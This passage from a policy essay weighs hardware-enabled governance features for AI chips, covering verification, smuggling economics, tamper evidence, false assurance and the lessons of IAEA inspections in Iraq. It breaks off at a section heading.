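On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, put the number of signatories at 1,224 and emphasized that they were asking for preparation, not an immediate slowdown. Their request doesn't mention chips, and while on-chip features would fit it, so would network taps or better auditing.

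Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, went further in September by calling for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) set out three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company, coordination within democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. He described the evaluators as the key to verifying any commitment, so he would rely mainly on people with access to the company to check compliance. He acknowledged "the challenges of verifying compliance" in agreements with authoritarian governments but named no technology to meet them.

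Amodei did want other rules about chips, urging policymakers not to sell advanced ones to China and to crack down on smuggling, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) again combined coordination with China and "holding the line on export controls". These aims conflict if verification relies on American chips, because chips that China never receives can't be used to monitor what it is doing. The more China relies on its own chips, the more an agreement would need verification features built by Chinese companies.

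Another difficulty is deciding what the chips should measure. The New Indian Express reports that Amodei took SALT as his model for a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve their successors, and objects that nobody can count a rate of self-improvement the way satellites could count missiles. From outside, a data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. A chip could report what happens inside, but Shavit's scheme was designed to detect large training runs, not to measure how fast AI is improving itself. A limit on that rate would need an agreed estimate of how much progress a given amount of computation produces, and a better algorithm could suddenly make that estimate wrong.

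The US and Chinese governments have asked for less. After their September summit, Amodei welcomed a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encouragement of further cooperation. A hotline lets each government warn the other about an accident, but not check the other's compliance. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to "prepare verification measures".

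The most explicit demand came earlier, from outside government. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China cap the size of training runs and verify the cap partly by tracking AI chips. Even this proposal does not necessarily require governance features built into the chips, since inspectors can track chips with serial numbers and site visits.

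## The value of preparing before the need is clear

No agreement yet depends on governance features in chips for verification, and none may ever do so. Supporters want the work to start anyway, because a government that decides in 2030 that it needs chips with these features will not be able to get them that year. Their argument rests on option value, the value of being able to act later even if one never does. Hospitals buy backup generators for the same reason, since they may never lose power but would have no time to install a generator if they did.

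Skeptics doubt that a feature that can shut down other people's chips is harmless when unused, as a switched-off generator is.

### Research, dormant features and activation

"Preparing" can mean three different things, and they differ in what they cost and in who gains power.

The cheapest way to prepare is research: building prototypes, attacking them and agreeing on technical standards. This work doesn't give anyone control over chips that someone else owns. CNAS suggested that university and commercial laboratories could develop tamper-proof enclosures, and that the government could offer a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of today's AI chips. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) described a prototype of their sealed design that would cost under $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor. They expected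 the prototype to give other researchers something to improve on, not to be fully secure.

Chipmakers could also ship chips with the feature built in but switched off. As CNAS says, features "need not be used immediately" once they are in the chips. Dormant features cost more than research, because chipmakers have to fit and test the extra parts, and they carry some risk even when nobody uses them. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a second processor, particularly one with extensive access to the AI chip, gives attackers more to attack.

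Activation comes last, when a government starts to require reports or licenses. Until then, the feature doesn't do what its supporters want, and owners don't have to deal with false alarms or expired licenses.

Disputes about preparing often fail to separate researching the mechanisms from deploying them. CNAS recommended a government working group to get the mechanisms into every export-controlled data-center AI chip, which goes well beyond research. Ansari advises governments to fund the research but not to pass laws that assume it has already succeeded, because unenforceable rules damage a regulator's credibility. A government could follow Ansari's advice and reject CNAS's. Nvidia's public objection to kill switches applies to putting them in customers' chips, but hardly to testing one in a laboratory.

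### How long the work would take

CNAS estimated in January 2024 that the engineering would take 18 months to four years, and this is still the best estimate available. In April 2026, Ansari used the same estimate and added four years, also CNAS's figure, for the chips to spread widely enough. The total is five and a half to eight years, which Ansari rounds to "6 to 8+".

If the leading firms had begun in January 2024, they would have finished the engineering between mid-2025 and the start of 2028. But according to Ansari, nobody has yet manufactured either main design (the sealed enclosure or the off-switches spread across the chip) or tested either against physical attack.

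Ansari rates mechanisms on a four-grade scale, which gives a better idea of which parts are slow. "Currently deployable" means working prototypes or products exist. "Near-term" means a mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" means it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means it is only a concept.

| Feature | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Location check in software | Near-term |
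| Remote attestation using security features already on the market | Near-term |
| Location check in tamper-resistant hardware | Requires R&D |
| Remote attestation that could withstand a government's attack | Requires R&D |
| On-chip metering of computation | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches and licenses enforced by hardware | Requires R&D |
| Limits on chip-to-chip communication built into the chip | Speculative |
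| Training runs that need several governments' signatures | Speculative |

Location checks and remote attestation each have a simpler version and a harder one that must withstand an attacker. The simpler versions are close to usable already, so most of the years of research on these features would go into making them hard to defeat.

Governments may also lose the option if they wait. They can require a feature in nearly every advanced chip only while a few firms in friendly countries make those chips. Ansari puts the end of that period at about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and about 2036 in an optimistic one. If work began in January 2027, development and deployment would finish between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. The fastest schedule would therefore finish at around the pessimistic date, and the slowest about a year before the optimistic one. Ansari's dates are rough judgments about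 how soon chipmaking will spread, so they support starting early but can't establish that any particular year is the last chance.

### How quickly new chips would outnumber old ones

The four years for deployment deserve a closer look, because the world's stock of AI chips is growing so fast. The governed share is the fraction of the world's AI computing power that sits on chips with a working governance feature. Suppose that total computing power multiplies by $g$ each year, that every chip sold after a certain day has the feature, and that no chips retire. After $t$ years the total has grown from 1 to $g^t$, while the old chips still provide 1, so

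$$\text{governed share} = 1 - \frac{1}{g^t}.$$

| Yearly growth ($g$) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 56% | 70% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 87.5% |
| 2.5 | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| 3 | 67% | 89% | 96% |

The row for 2.5 is closest to current growth. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5 times per year since 2024. If that rate holds, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a similar figure of 2.6 for a year's growth in computing capacity. The total stock grew faster in 2025, tripling by Epoch AI's estimate.

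If total computing power grows by a factor of 2.5 each year and all new chips are governed, half of all computing power would be on governed chips within about nine months, and 97% within four years. A four-year deployment is therefore necessary only if the verifier needs almost complete coverage.

The formula overstates the governed share, though, mainly because chipmakers keep selling the old model after the new one appears. It also leaves out the retirement of old chips, which would raise the share, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes the effect on the total stock as small. Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up about 41% of the computing power Nvidia sold in the last quarter of 2024, when they first appear in Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, and about 97% a year later. By late October 2025, they held about 56% of the computing power in all the Nvidia chips sold since 2022, compared with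 the 70% the formula would have predicted.

The feature also has to be in every company's chips. Nvidia accounted for just over 60% of total computing power in Epoch AI's January 2026 figures. If only 60% of new capacity had the feature, the governed share would be about 50% after two years, not 84%, and could never pass 60%.

Governance that starts late can quickly cover a high percentage of computing power and still leave a large amount outside the system. Epoch AI's estimates add up to about 18 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to late 2025. A leading model might need 100,000 H100s, so these older chips could in principle supply about 180 training runs of that size at once. They belong to many owners and most are presumably busy, but an agreement that banned training above a fixed size would have to account for them. At current growth, every two-year delay multiplies the amount of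 ungoverned computing power by about six.

### When preparation is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the chance that the feature is needed, $D$ the yearly cost of being unready, and $L$ the number of years that early preparation saves. Let $C$ be the cost of preparing, $q$ the chance that someone abuses the feature, and $H$ the harm from that abuse. Preparing makes sense if

$$p \times D \times L > C + q \times H.$$

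Suppose, using invented numbers, that being unready costs $50 billion a year, and that preparation costs $2 billion, saves three years, and carries no risk of abuse. Preparation then pays if the chance of need is above 1.3%. With a 5% chance of abuse that would do $100 billion of harm, the threshold rises to 4.7%.

Many people would put the chance of need higher than that, which seems to make a strong case for preparing. But the calculation treats research and dormant features as a single purchase. Suppose research costs $0.2 billion of the total and saves two of the three years, while dormant features cost the other $1.8 billion, save one more year and carry all the risk of abuse. Research is then worthwhile if $p$ is above 0.2%, but dormant features are worthwhile only if it is above 13.6%.

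If the chance of need is 8%, the combined test favors the whole program, with an expected gain of $5 billion. Research alone would gain $7.8 billion, and adding the dormant features would reduce that by $2.8 billion. A strong case for research can therefore make the whole program look worthwhile even when the case for new hardware is weak.

The result also depends heavily on the harm from abuse, $H$, which is very hard to estimate. If $H$ were $1 trillion, the threshold for the whole program would be about 35%. In addition, $p$ must be the probability that the need arises, that governments are willing to use the feature, and that it works when they do, because having it ready has no value otherwise.

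### Dormant powers

The usual objection to shipping a feature disabled is that someone will enable it for a purpose its designers never intended. Once millions of chips contain an off-switch, a government can put it to a new use just by issuing a rule, without having to persuade chipmakers to redesign anything.

A voluntary feature can quickly become compulsory. About six months after releasing its Fleet Intelligence software, Nvidia announced that foreign neoclouds would have to install it. This is weak evidence about kill switches, since the software monitors chips for the company that sells them and Nvidia announced the requirement openly. But the requirement was much easier to impose because the software already existed.

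The design proposed by Petrie and colleagues might require owners to install new firmware about every three months to keep the chip's rules and security up to date. They recognize that officials could use these updates as a "ratchet" to impose ever more intrusive rules, and propose two technical limits. First, the chip would reject any update that lacked signatures from a set number of authorized parties, such as five governments out of seven. Second, the owner could always return to a permanently approved set of minimal rules, for instance one that only limits how many chips can work together.

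Requiring several signatures would stop one government from acting alone if the signers are independent. The cryptography is easier than deciding who gets to sign and what happens if a signer doesn't respond. Ansari rates training runs that need several governments' approval as "speculative" because of questions like these, and firmware updates would raise them too.

The right to return to minimal rules protects owners better, but it also weakens the option. An owner could use that right to reject a new rule in the emergency the feature was built for. The minimal rules would also become outdated. A limit on cluster size that prevents dangerous training today might not prevent it after better algorithms reduce the computation required, and nobody could tighten rules that owners have a permanent right to return to.

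Petrie and colleagues also argue that governments could achieve similar control without special chips, by allowing only licensed cloud companies to buy powerful chips and ordering those companies to monitor their customers. This is a fair point, because only the harm that special chips add should count against them. It is strongest within a government's own territory. A government can't easily give orders to cloud companies abroad, but it can reach chips in any country if it controls their firmware updates.

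The objection is strong enough to rule out dormant off-switches that a single government controls. It is much weaker against a dormant location check, which can't stop a chip, and it barely applies to research. It also doesn't rule out activating a mechanism if a legislature openly decides that a particular power is needed, but skeptics fear that such a decision will be too easy to make once the hardware is in place.

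### Choosing the wrong standard

Chips designed now would have to enforce rules that nobody has written yet, and AI methods change faster than hardware does. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Ansari notes that the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, or 64-fold in three years. Developers can also make a model more capable by having it compute for longer when it answers, or train a small model on the outputs of a large one. A meter designed only to count training operations would miss much of this.

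Communication limits have the same problem. One version would restrict a chip to communicating at less than one gigabyte per second outside its approved group. Startups have since trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by current standards, but they suggest that a limit fixed in hardware could lose much of its effect during the chip's lifetime.

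Security methods also weaken over time. Ansari describes an off-switch design that permanently wires the verifier's public keys into the chip. If a future quantum computer could forge the signatures those keys check, a software update could not fix the problem, and the owner would need a new chip.

The programmable rules that Petrie and colleagues propose would let whoever signs the updates change the limit, or what it measures, after the chip was sold. This would fix most mistakes in the rules, but not mistakes in the physical parts, such as a seal that turns out to be easy to open. It also worsens the problem of dormant powers, because a chip that will accept any rule gives the signers more power. A fixed limit on cluster size may become obsolete, but the owner knows what it can do.

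The risk of choosing the wrong standard is a strong reason not to ship fixed rules in hardware, but a weaker reason not to ship programmable ones. It is also a reason to fund research, so that engineers can find mistakes before millions of chips contain them. Once chips have the governance features, the same risk supports activating them gradually. CNAS recommended relying on the features first where evasion is less likely, then extending them to harder cases as testing improved the features.

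### Arriving too late

CNAS warned in January 2024 that if AI continued to advance at the pace of the previous two years, the need for highly effective controls could become acute within several years. Almost three years later, employees of leading AI companies are asking for ways to slow development.

By CNAS's range, redesigned chips could be ready between mid-2028 and the start of 2031 if a full engineering effort began in January 2027. At current growth, and if every new chip had the feature, governed chips would provide 84% of computing power two years later, between mid-2030 and the start of 2033. A crisis in 2028 would come before redesigned chips could make much difference.

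Whether late hardware is still useful depends on the kind of harm. The break-even test counts the same loss for each year the hardware is needed but not ready, so a feature that arrives two years late still prevents the loss in every later year. This suits a lasting problem, such as checking an arms-control agreement for decades, but not harm that happens once and can't be undone. If a developer trains a dangerous model and the weights spread, a chip that would have prevented the training arrives too late to help.

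The objection therefore rules out redesigned chips, and the research meant to produce them, as an answer to irreversible harm in the next few years, but it does not defeat the long-term case. It is also weaker against features that chipmakers can add through firmware updates, which CNAS thought could reach exported chips in the short term. Someone who expects a crisis soon would have to activate these weaker firmware checks on existing chips before engineers have had time to harden them.

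## Whether a safeguard must be unbreakable

A safeguard can be worth having even if it is breakable. Skeptics often argue that a determined owner will eventually break any protection on a chip that the owner controls, and they are probably right. The safeguard's value depends on who could break it, what resources they would need, how many chips the same attack would work on, and whether anyone would notice.

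Even the term "tamper-proof" is relative, because it covers only the attackers worth worrying about. O'Gara and colleagues call a measure tamper-resistant if some of those attackers can't afford to defeat it but others can. The same sealed enclosure could be tamper-proof when the only likely attacker is a reseller, but only tamper-resistant when a government is also likely to attack it.

### Resellers, large firms and states

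A reseller that buys chips legally in one country to sell illegally in another may have plenty of money but few engineers. It needs a way around the safeguard that is easy to repeat, and it would probably buy one rather than invent it. A large firm, such as a cloud company, has capable engineers and tens of thousands of chips, but it could lose its customers and its supply of new chips if someone exposed it. A state has laboratories that can examine and alter individual chips, and it may be able to pressure the companies that design or make them.

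Ansari expects companies that want to evade the rules to look mainly for flaws in firmware and license checks, which designers can in principle prevent with existing techniques. Well-funded groups outside government could also attack the hardware physically, though only selectively. Altering thousands of chips one by one would be uneconomic even for states, which have better equipment. Ansari sees a more serious threat in a state interfering with the design or the factory, because one hidden change there would reach every chip in a production run.

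How much an attacker fears discovery matters as much as its resources. CNAS calls a setting "minimally adversarial" when attackers won't spend much and badly want to avoid discovery. A domestic cloud company that finds a reporting rule expensive would probably be this kind of attacker. Signed firmware and ordinary audits may be enough against such a company, because it would have to break the law deliberately and risk leaving evidence.

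In a "covertly adversarial" setting, attackers will spend a lot but want to keep the attack secret. Examples include smuggling rings and a government that cheats on a treaty while claiming to comply. The safeguard has to make a secret attack either expensive or likely to be discovered.

"Openly adversarial" attackers will spend heavily and don't care who knows they tampered with the chips. A government that has seized a foreign company's chips is one example. Evidence of tampering won't deter it, so the safeguard has to stop the chips from working. A treaty member can also become openly adversarial overnight by withdrawing from the treaty, and the chips in its data centers would then have only the protection that engineers designed years earlier.

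### A smuggler's calculation

Suppose a smuggling ring wants to sell chips that stop working without a license. Developing a way around the license costs $20 million, and applying it costs $500 per chip. Each smuggled chip earns the ring an extra $10,000 before these costs. (All these numbers are invented.) If the ring smuggles $n$ chips, the bypass costs it

$$\frac{\$20{,}000{,}000}{n} + \$500$$

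per chip. For 1,000 chips this comes to $20,500 each, about twice what the ring would gain. For 100,000 chips it is only $700. The bypass starts to pay at about 2,100 chips, where the $9,500 left on each chip covers the development cost.

The license would therefore stop a dealer who sells a few hundred chips a year, but not a front company that orders 10,000 for a data center in Malaysia. That company would still make $75 million after paying for the bypass. Doubling the bypass's development cost would only raise the break-even point to about 4,200 chips. Raising its cost per chip above $10,000 would make it unprofitable at any scale, so designers should care more about the cost per chip than the development cost.

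The ring also has to consider the chance $q$ that it loses the chips, because officials seize them on the way or find a way to stop them later. If each chip cost $25,000 to buy, a lost chip costs the ring that price as well as the $10,000 it would have earned. The bypass then pays only if

$$n > \frac{\$20{,}000{,}000}{\$9{,}500 - q \times \$35{,}000}.$$

| Chance of losing a chip | Expected gain per chip before development costs | Chips needed to break even |
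|---|---|---|
| 0% | $9,500 | about 2,100 |
| 10% | $6,000 | about 3,300 |
| 20% | $2,500 | 8,000 |
| 28% | –$300 | no number is enough |

Smuggling would stop being profitable at about a 29% chance of loss if there were no license to bypass, and even a very large ring has to stop at about 27% when there is one. The cost of the bypass hardly affects a ring that large, so a feature has to deter it mainly by raising the chance of loss. A location check could do this by letting investigators see which chips have gone missing and who bought them.

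A feature that many people could break can still help export enforcement, as long as officials don't overrate it and relax their other checks. If it drives out small dealers and makes large rings easier to catch, fewer chips reach China. But the added cost won't necessarily deter buyers who aren't seeking resale profits. A military laboratory that badly needs 1,000 chips might pay an extra $20,500 for each.

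### When one flaw opens every chip

A class break is a flaw that, once found, defeats the safeguard on every chip of the same design. Giving each chip its own private key is a partial defense, because a thief who copies one key can impersonate only one chip. If copying a key took $12,000 in laboratory work each time, the smugglers would lose money on every chip. But all chips of one design run the same firmware and accept licenses from the same issuer. A flaw in that firmware, or the theft of the issuer's signing key, could defeat the safeguard on all of them.

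The $20 million bypass is a class break, since the ring pays for the discovery once and can use it on any number of chips. If the ring sells its method cheaply or someone publishes it, the next smuggler pays only $500 per chip and profits from the first chip, so the threshold of 2,100 chips disappears and the small dealers come back.

Someone who finds such a flaw may have little reason to report it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that technology companies rarely offer more than $100,000 for reports of even critical hardware flaws, and that Nvidia had no reward program. The front company in the example could pay the finder hundreds of times as much as such a reward.

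O'Gara and colleagues suggest that using a variety of chip designs would limit the damage from an attack, because an attacker who broke one design could reach only a fraction of all chips. This would help a treaty body, which cares about the total computing power outside its control. It would do less against smugglers, who can buy whichever design is broken. The short working life of AI chips, which O'Gara and colleagues put at around three years, helps in both cases if each new generation fixes the flaws of the last.

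### What forced updates can restore

A chipmaker that learns of a flaw in its firmware can fix it, but a smuggler won't want to install the fix. The CNAS design therefore blocks any chip that lacks current firmware. The chip also has to reject older versions, or the owner could reinstall the flawed one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this "roll-back protection" and describes it as critical for any firmware-based rule that changes over time.

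Forced updates turn the smugglers' one-time cost into a recurring one. If the maker closes the current flaw once a year and a chip lasts three years, the ring needs three bypasses. At the same prices as before, it has to smuggle about 7,100 chips to break even. If the maker instead issued an update every three months and each one closed the current flaw, the ring would need twelve bypasses and 60,000 chips.

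There is some evidence that updates work this way. Baker and colleagues give the example of the iPhone. "Jailbreaks" that removed Apple's restrictions were common in the early to mid-2010s, but by 2024 publicly known methods worked only on phones that had gone several years without an update. Governments and criminals may have secret methods.

That secrecy is one reason updates restore only part of the protection. A maker can't deliberately fix a flaw it doesn't know about. A thorough enough break might also disable the check for current firmware, so the chip would keep running without updates. Updates usually can't repair flaws in the hardware itself, either. Baker and colleagues illustrate the cost of replacing flawed chips with 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-center GPUs that Nvidia shipped in 2023, which would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. Few governments would order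 a replacement on that scale to stop smuggling.

### How well existing hardware has held up

Chip security has a poor record against people with physical access to the hardware. One expert told Baker and colleagues that whenever security researchers got hold of a hardware security module, a component built specifically to protect secrets, they broke its guarantees. By Intel's count, researchers in 2024 found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's technologies for protecting computations and verifying hardware. Such counts are hard to interpret because they depend on how hard people look and don't show what an attack would cost on 10,000 chips. But they make it unwise to assume that an untested design is secure.

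In 2025, researchers with physical access to commercial hardware defeated the protections behind its remote attestation. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* described the vulnerabilities as major. Intel replied in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the work did not change its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope for its products. AMD gave the same reason for not planning a fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments* (2025).

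These replies are reasonable for the market the companies serve. A bank that rents a server wants protection from hackers and other customers, and can rely on the cloud company's guards to keep strangers away from the machine. Under an export control or a treaty, however, the attacker may be the party that employs the guards. The chipmakers in effect confirmed that they do not sell protection against that party.

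Skeptics can fairly cite the finding against any plan to use the attestation on sale today to verify a hostile state's compliance. Some supporters of confidential computing are also worried. *Confidential Computing's Inconvenient Truth* (2026), a post on the blog Unmitigated Risk whose writer professes belief in the technology, says that its record of vulnerabilities grows every year and that its attestation systems don't work at scale.

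Supporters can reply that the finding confirms what they had already said. CNAS warned in January 2024 that commercial versions typically aren't built to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and that companies would have to harden them first. Gloria Z (2026) adds in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that AI companies have a commercial interest in improving such hardware, because they already use it to promise their customers privacy. But Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem is whether outsiders can audit the hardware, and better protection against physical attack would not solve that.

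Both readings are compatible with the evidence. The finding is a strong reason not to rely on current products in covertly or openly adversarial settings. It matters much less for a domestic company that would never risk opening its servers, and it doesn't show that hardware designed for hostile owners would fail in the same way.

### Catching a treaty violation in time

Members of a treaty have to discover another member's cheating before the forbidden model exists and its owner can copy it. A feature that only makes cheating expensive isn't enough, because a government might pay almost anything for a decisive lead in AI.

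Suppose a government wants 10,000 chips for a forbidden training run, and its laboratories can defeat the safeguard on 20 chips a day. Preparing the chips would take 500 days. If the run took another 90, the other members would have 590 days to notice. Inspectors who visited once a year would have a chance to find altered chips before the run began, even though the laboratories had defeated the safeguard on every chip they tried.

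This is why tamper evidence may be enough for a treaty. To cheat secretly, the government has to get into thousands of chips without leaving a trace on any that inspectors might choose, because the inspectors need to find only one broken seal. Ansari recommends this standard and compares it to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Baker and colleagues similarly propose sealed cases and routine inspections of a random sample for monitoring devices that sit outside the AI chip.

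Tamper evidence is also easier to build. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists anti-tamper hardware as an unsolved problem. O'Gara and colleagues explain that much of the existing work concerns low-power devices such as smart cards, whereas AI chips draw hundreds of watts and any enclosure has to let the heat out. False alarms also do less harm with tamper evidence. A seal that wrongly looks broken wastes some of an inspector's time, but an enclosure that wrongly detects an intruder may wipe its keys and disable an expensive chip.

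A seal doesn't reveal a software attack that unlocks a chip without anyone touching it, or a change made at the factory before the inspector applies the seal. If a class break unlocked all 10,000 chips at once, the warning time would fall from 590 days to 90, and there might be no broken seal to find. Inspectors would have to visit more often than every 90 days and would need other evidence of the run, such as the data center's power use or network traffic.

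Inspectors also need to know where the chips are and have permission to enter those sites. A treaty can provide for both. Export enforcement is harder, because a seal on a smuggled chip is of little use once the chip is in a Chinese data center that no American official can visit. Seals could still help in Malaysia if BIS or the exporter sent someone to inspect them.

### Shutting down chips that a state holds

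Security requirements are strictest for a feature that has to stop a state from using chips it openly holds. The state isn't worried about leaving evidence of tampering and won't let inspectors in. It can take apart as many chips as it likes to look for a flaw, and the maker can't force a fix onto chips that the state has disconnected.

Even this feature would not have to be perfect, because chips lose value as they age. Suppose a government seizes 100,000 chips and can restore 20 a day in a laboratory. After three years it would have about 22,000 working again, and they would be near the end of their useful lives. The shutdown would have denied it most of the computing power it seized. But if the government found a class break in the first month, the shutdown would have achieved almost nothing.

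Off-switches in firmware may have a single weak point. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes avoiding this by spreading thousands of security blocks across the chip. But if the blocks share a design, a logic error in it could make them all vulnerable. Ansari also doubts that the published budget of about 40,000 transistors per block leaves enough room for defenses against physical attack.

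Baker and colleagues think that without a major effort, which might include replacing millions of chips, on-chip mechanisms will probably have design flaws that nobody can repair. They acknowledge that existing mechanisms might still be secure enough. A government could reasonably take that chance with a location check meant to catch smugglers, where a failure would let some extra chips through. It would take a much larger risk by selling a rival 100,000 chips because it expected to be able to turn them off.

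## The danger of trusting a safeguard that has failed

A government that would otherwise withhold chips from a rival may sell them if they have an off-switch. If the switch then fails, the government is worse off than if nobody had built it. This problem is called false assurance. People trust a safeguard more than they should, and relax other protections as a result.

A safeguard can be weak without causing false assurance. A location check that catches a third of smuggled chips still gives investigators leads they would otherwise lack. It makes smuggling worse only if officials relax other controls because of it, for example by approving riskier buyers or cutting inspections.

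Supporters want some of this relaxation. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* argues that verification would let governments avoid the trade-off between spreading AI widely and keeping it secure. Wider access would then be the main benefit of verification, and its safety would depend on how well the verification works.

### A tenfold increase in exports

Suppose a country exports 100,000 chips a year and smugglers divert 10% of them. Officials introduce a check that they believe catches 90% of diversion, leaving 1%. They conclude that exports could grow tenfold with no more diversion than before. In fact the check catches only 45%, leaving 5.5%. (These numbers are invented.)

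| Chips exported | Diversion officials expect | Actual diversion |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000, no check | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000, with the check | 1,000 | 5,500 |
| 182,000, with the check | about 1,800 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000, with the check | 10,000 | 55,000 |

The weak check cuts diversion almost in half at the old level of exports, but at the new level smugglers get more than five times as many chips as they did with no check. Honest buyers also get 810,000 more chips. Some people might accept the extra smuggling in exchange, but the officials didn't know they were making that choice.

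If a check catches a share $c$ of diversion, exports can grow by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-c}$$

before diversion passes its old level. That is 10 for a 90% check and about 1.8 for a 45% check. The limit rises steeply for good checks, so small errors matter more there. Officials who believe a check catches 95% will allow exports to grow 20-fold, and if it really catches 90%, diversion doubles. The same five-point error between 50% and 45% would raise diversion by only a tenth.

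The example assumes that once a diversion is caught, the chips are recovered or disabled before they are much use. A location check alone doesn't do this. If officials learn that chips have gone to China but can't recover or disable them, 10% of exports still reach the wrong users, and any growth in exports increases the number of diverted chips. The example also keeps the smugglers' share at 10%, although looser rules might attract more smugglers.

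Skeptics who expect governments never to loosen export controls can't also object that governments will loosen them because they trust a failed safeguard. But officials can relax in less visible ways. For example, Congress might see a working location check as a reason not to hire more export control officers.

### Clean reports from the most capable smugglers

An average catch rate doesn't show which smugglers are being caught. Suppose small dealers divert half of the smuggled chips and a well-funded ring diverts the other half. The check catches 85% of the dealers' chips but only 5% of the ring's, because the ring has found a way to fake the replies. The average is still 45%, but the ring now accounts for 86% of the chips that get through.

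Before the check, an official would give a random shipment a 5% chance of belonging to a dealer and a 5% chance of belonging to the ring. After a clean report, the chance that it belongs to a dealer falls to 0.8%, but the chance that it belongs to the ring is still 5%. The report is therefore good evidence against dealers, who worry officials least, but almost no evidence against the ring. Officials worry most about the ring because a group able to defeat the check is also more likely to be supplying a military laboratory.

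Repeating the check doesn't solve this. If each monthly check had an independent 45% chance of exposing a smuggled chip, fewer than one smuggled chip in a thousand would pass for a whole year. But a smuggling ring that has copied the chip's private key passes every check the same way, so a year of clean replies may be little better evidence than one reply, even though it looks overwhelming.

The smuggling officials catch can mislead them further. In this example, 94% of the chips they recover come from small dealers, so they might reasonably but wrongly conclude that most smugglers are amateurs.

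Researchers have tested some real checks only on users who weren't trying to evade them. Ansari reports that software for recognizing AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signs has reached 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Nobody has systematically tested it on developers who disguise their work, and it becomes less accurate when developers spread training across several cloud providers. A regulator who applied the 95% figure to a developer determined to cheat would make the same mistake as the officials in the example.

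### What inspectors missed in Iraq

International nuclear inspections in Iraq involved a mistake of this kind. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iraq had to declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Before 1991, inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research center twice a year, where they checked two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a storage facility. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, says these areas made up little more than a quarter of the site.

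On November 27, 1990, a few months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the IAEA announced that its inspectors had accounted for all the material under safeguards. Douglas Hogg, a British Foreign Office minister, told Parliament this a week later (Hansard, 1990). On December 11, another member asked the government to seek a report on how reliable the inspection had been. Hogg replied, "No; we have confidence in the IAEA's safeguards inspection procedures" (Hansard, 1990).

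The inspectors seem to have been right about the material they checked. A new team arrived in May 1991, after the Gulf War, and quickly located most of the declared material, which Iraqi staff helped measure. Elsewhere at Tuwaitha, the team found buildings stripped of equipment, signs of burned records, and debris scattered to hide traces of earlier work.

In June, while a later team waited at the gate of a military camp, two of its members climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying equipment for enriching uranium. In July, Iraq admitted to nearly 400 tonnes of unreported natural uranium and to three methods of enrichment. Iraq had described one of its enrichment plants, at Tarmiya, as a transformer factory.

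Baute (2004), who then headed the IAEA's Iraq office, writes in *Timeline Iraq* that Iraq's nuclear weapons program had escaped detection for a decade. Much of it had been in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a site that inspectors visited twice a year. Hogg told Parliament in November 1991 that the inspectors' reports had indicated no significant diversion of safeguarded material, and that Iraq had nevertheless circumvented the safeguards (Hansard, 1991). Both statements were true because inspectors had checked whether Iraq still had the material it declared, while governments wanted to know whether it was trying to build a bomb.

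Chip checks would leave the same gap if they covered only registered chips.

Iraq is weaker evidence that the inspections made governments relax. Hogg's reply shows only that one minister declined a second opinion. Thorne mentions years of press speculation about secret work, so not everyone was reassured. Nobody can know whether governments would have looked harder without the inspections.

Afterwards, the IAEA began to assess each country's nuclear activities as a whole instead of one facility at a time, and its inspectors began wiping surfaces for tiny particles that could reveal undeclared work. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places, but only in countries that accept it.

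The IAEA now also separates the two conclusions that people confused in 1990. For 2024, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 countries with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. For 61 countries, it could reach a conclusion only about declared material. A 2026 EU statement, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), still reports the broader conclusion for 75 countries, with evaluation continuing for 63.

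A chip verifier might often be able to confirm that registered chips are where their owners claim, but only rarely that a country has no unregistered chips. It could report these as separate findings, so that a minister would be less likely to mistake the first for the second.

### Suspecting honest users

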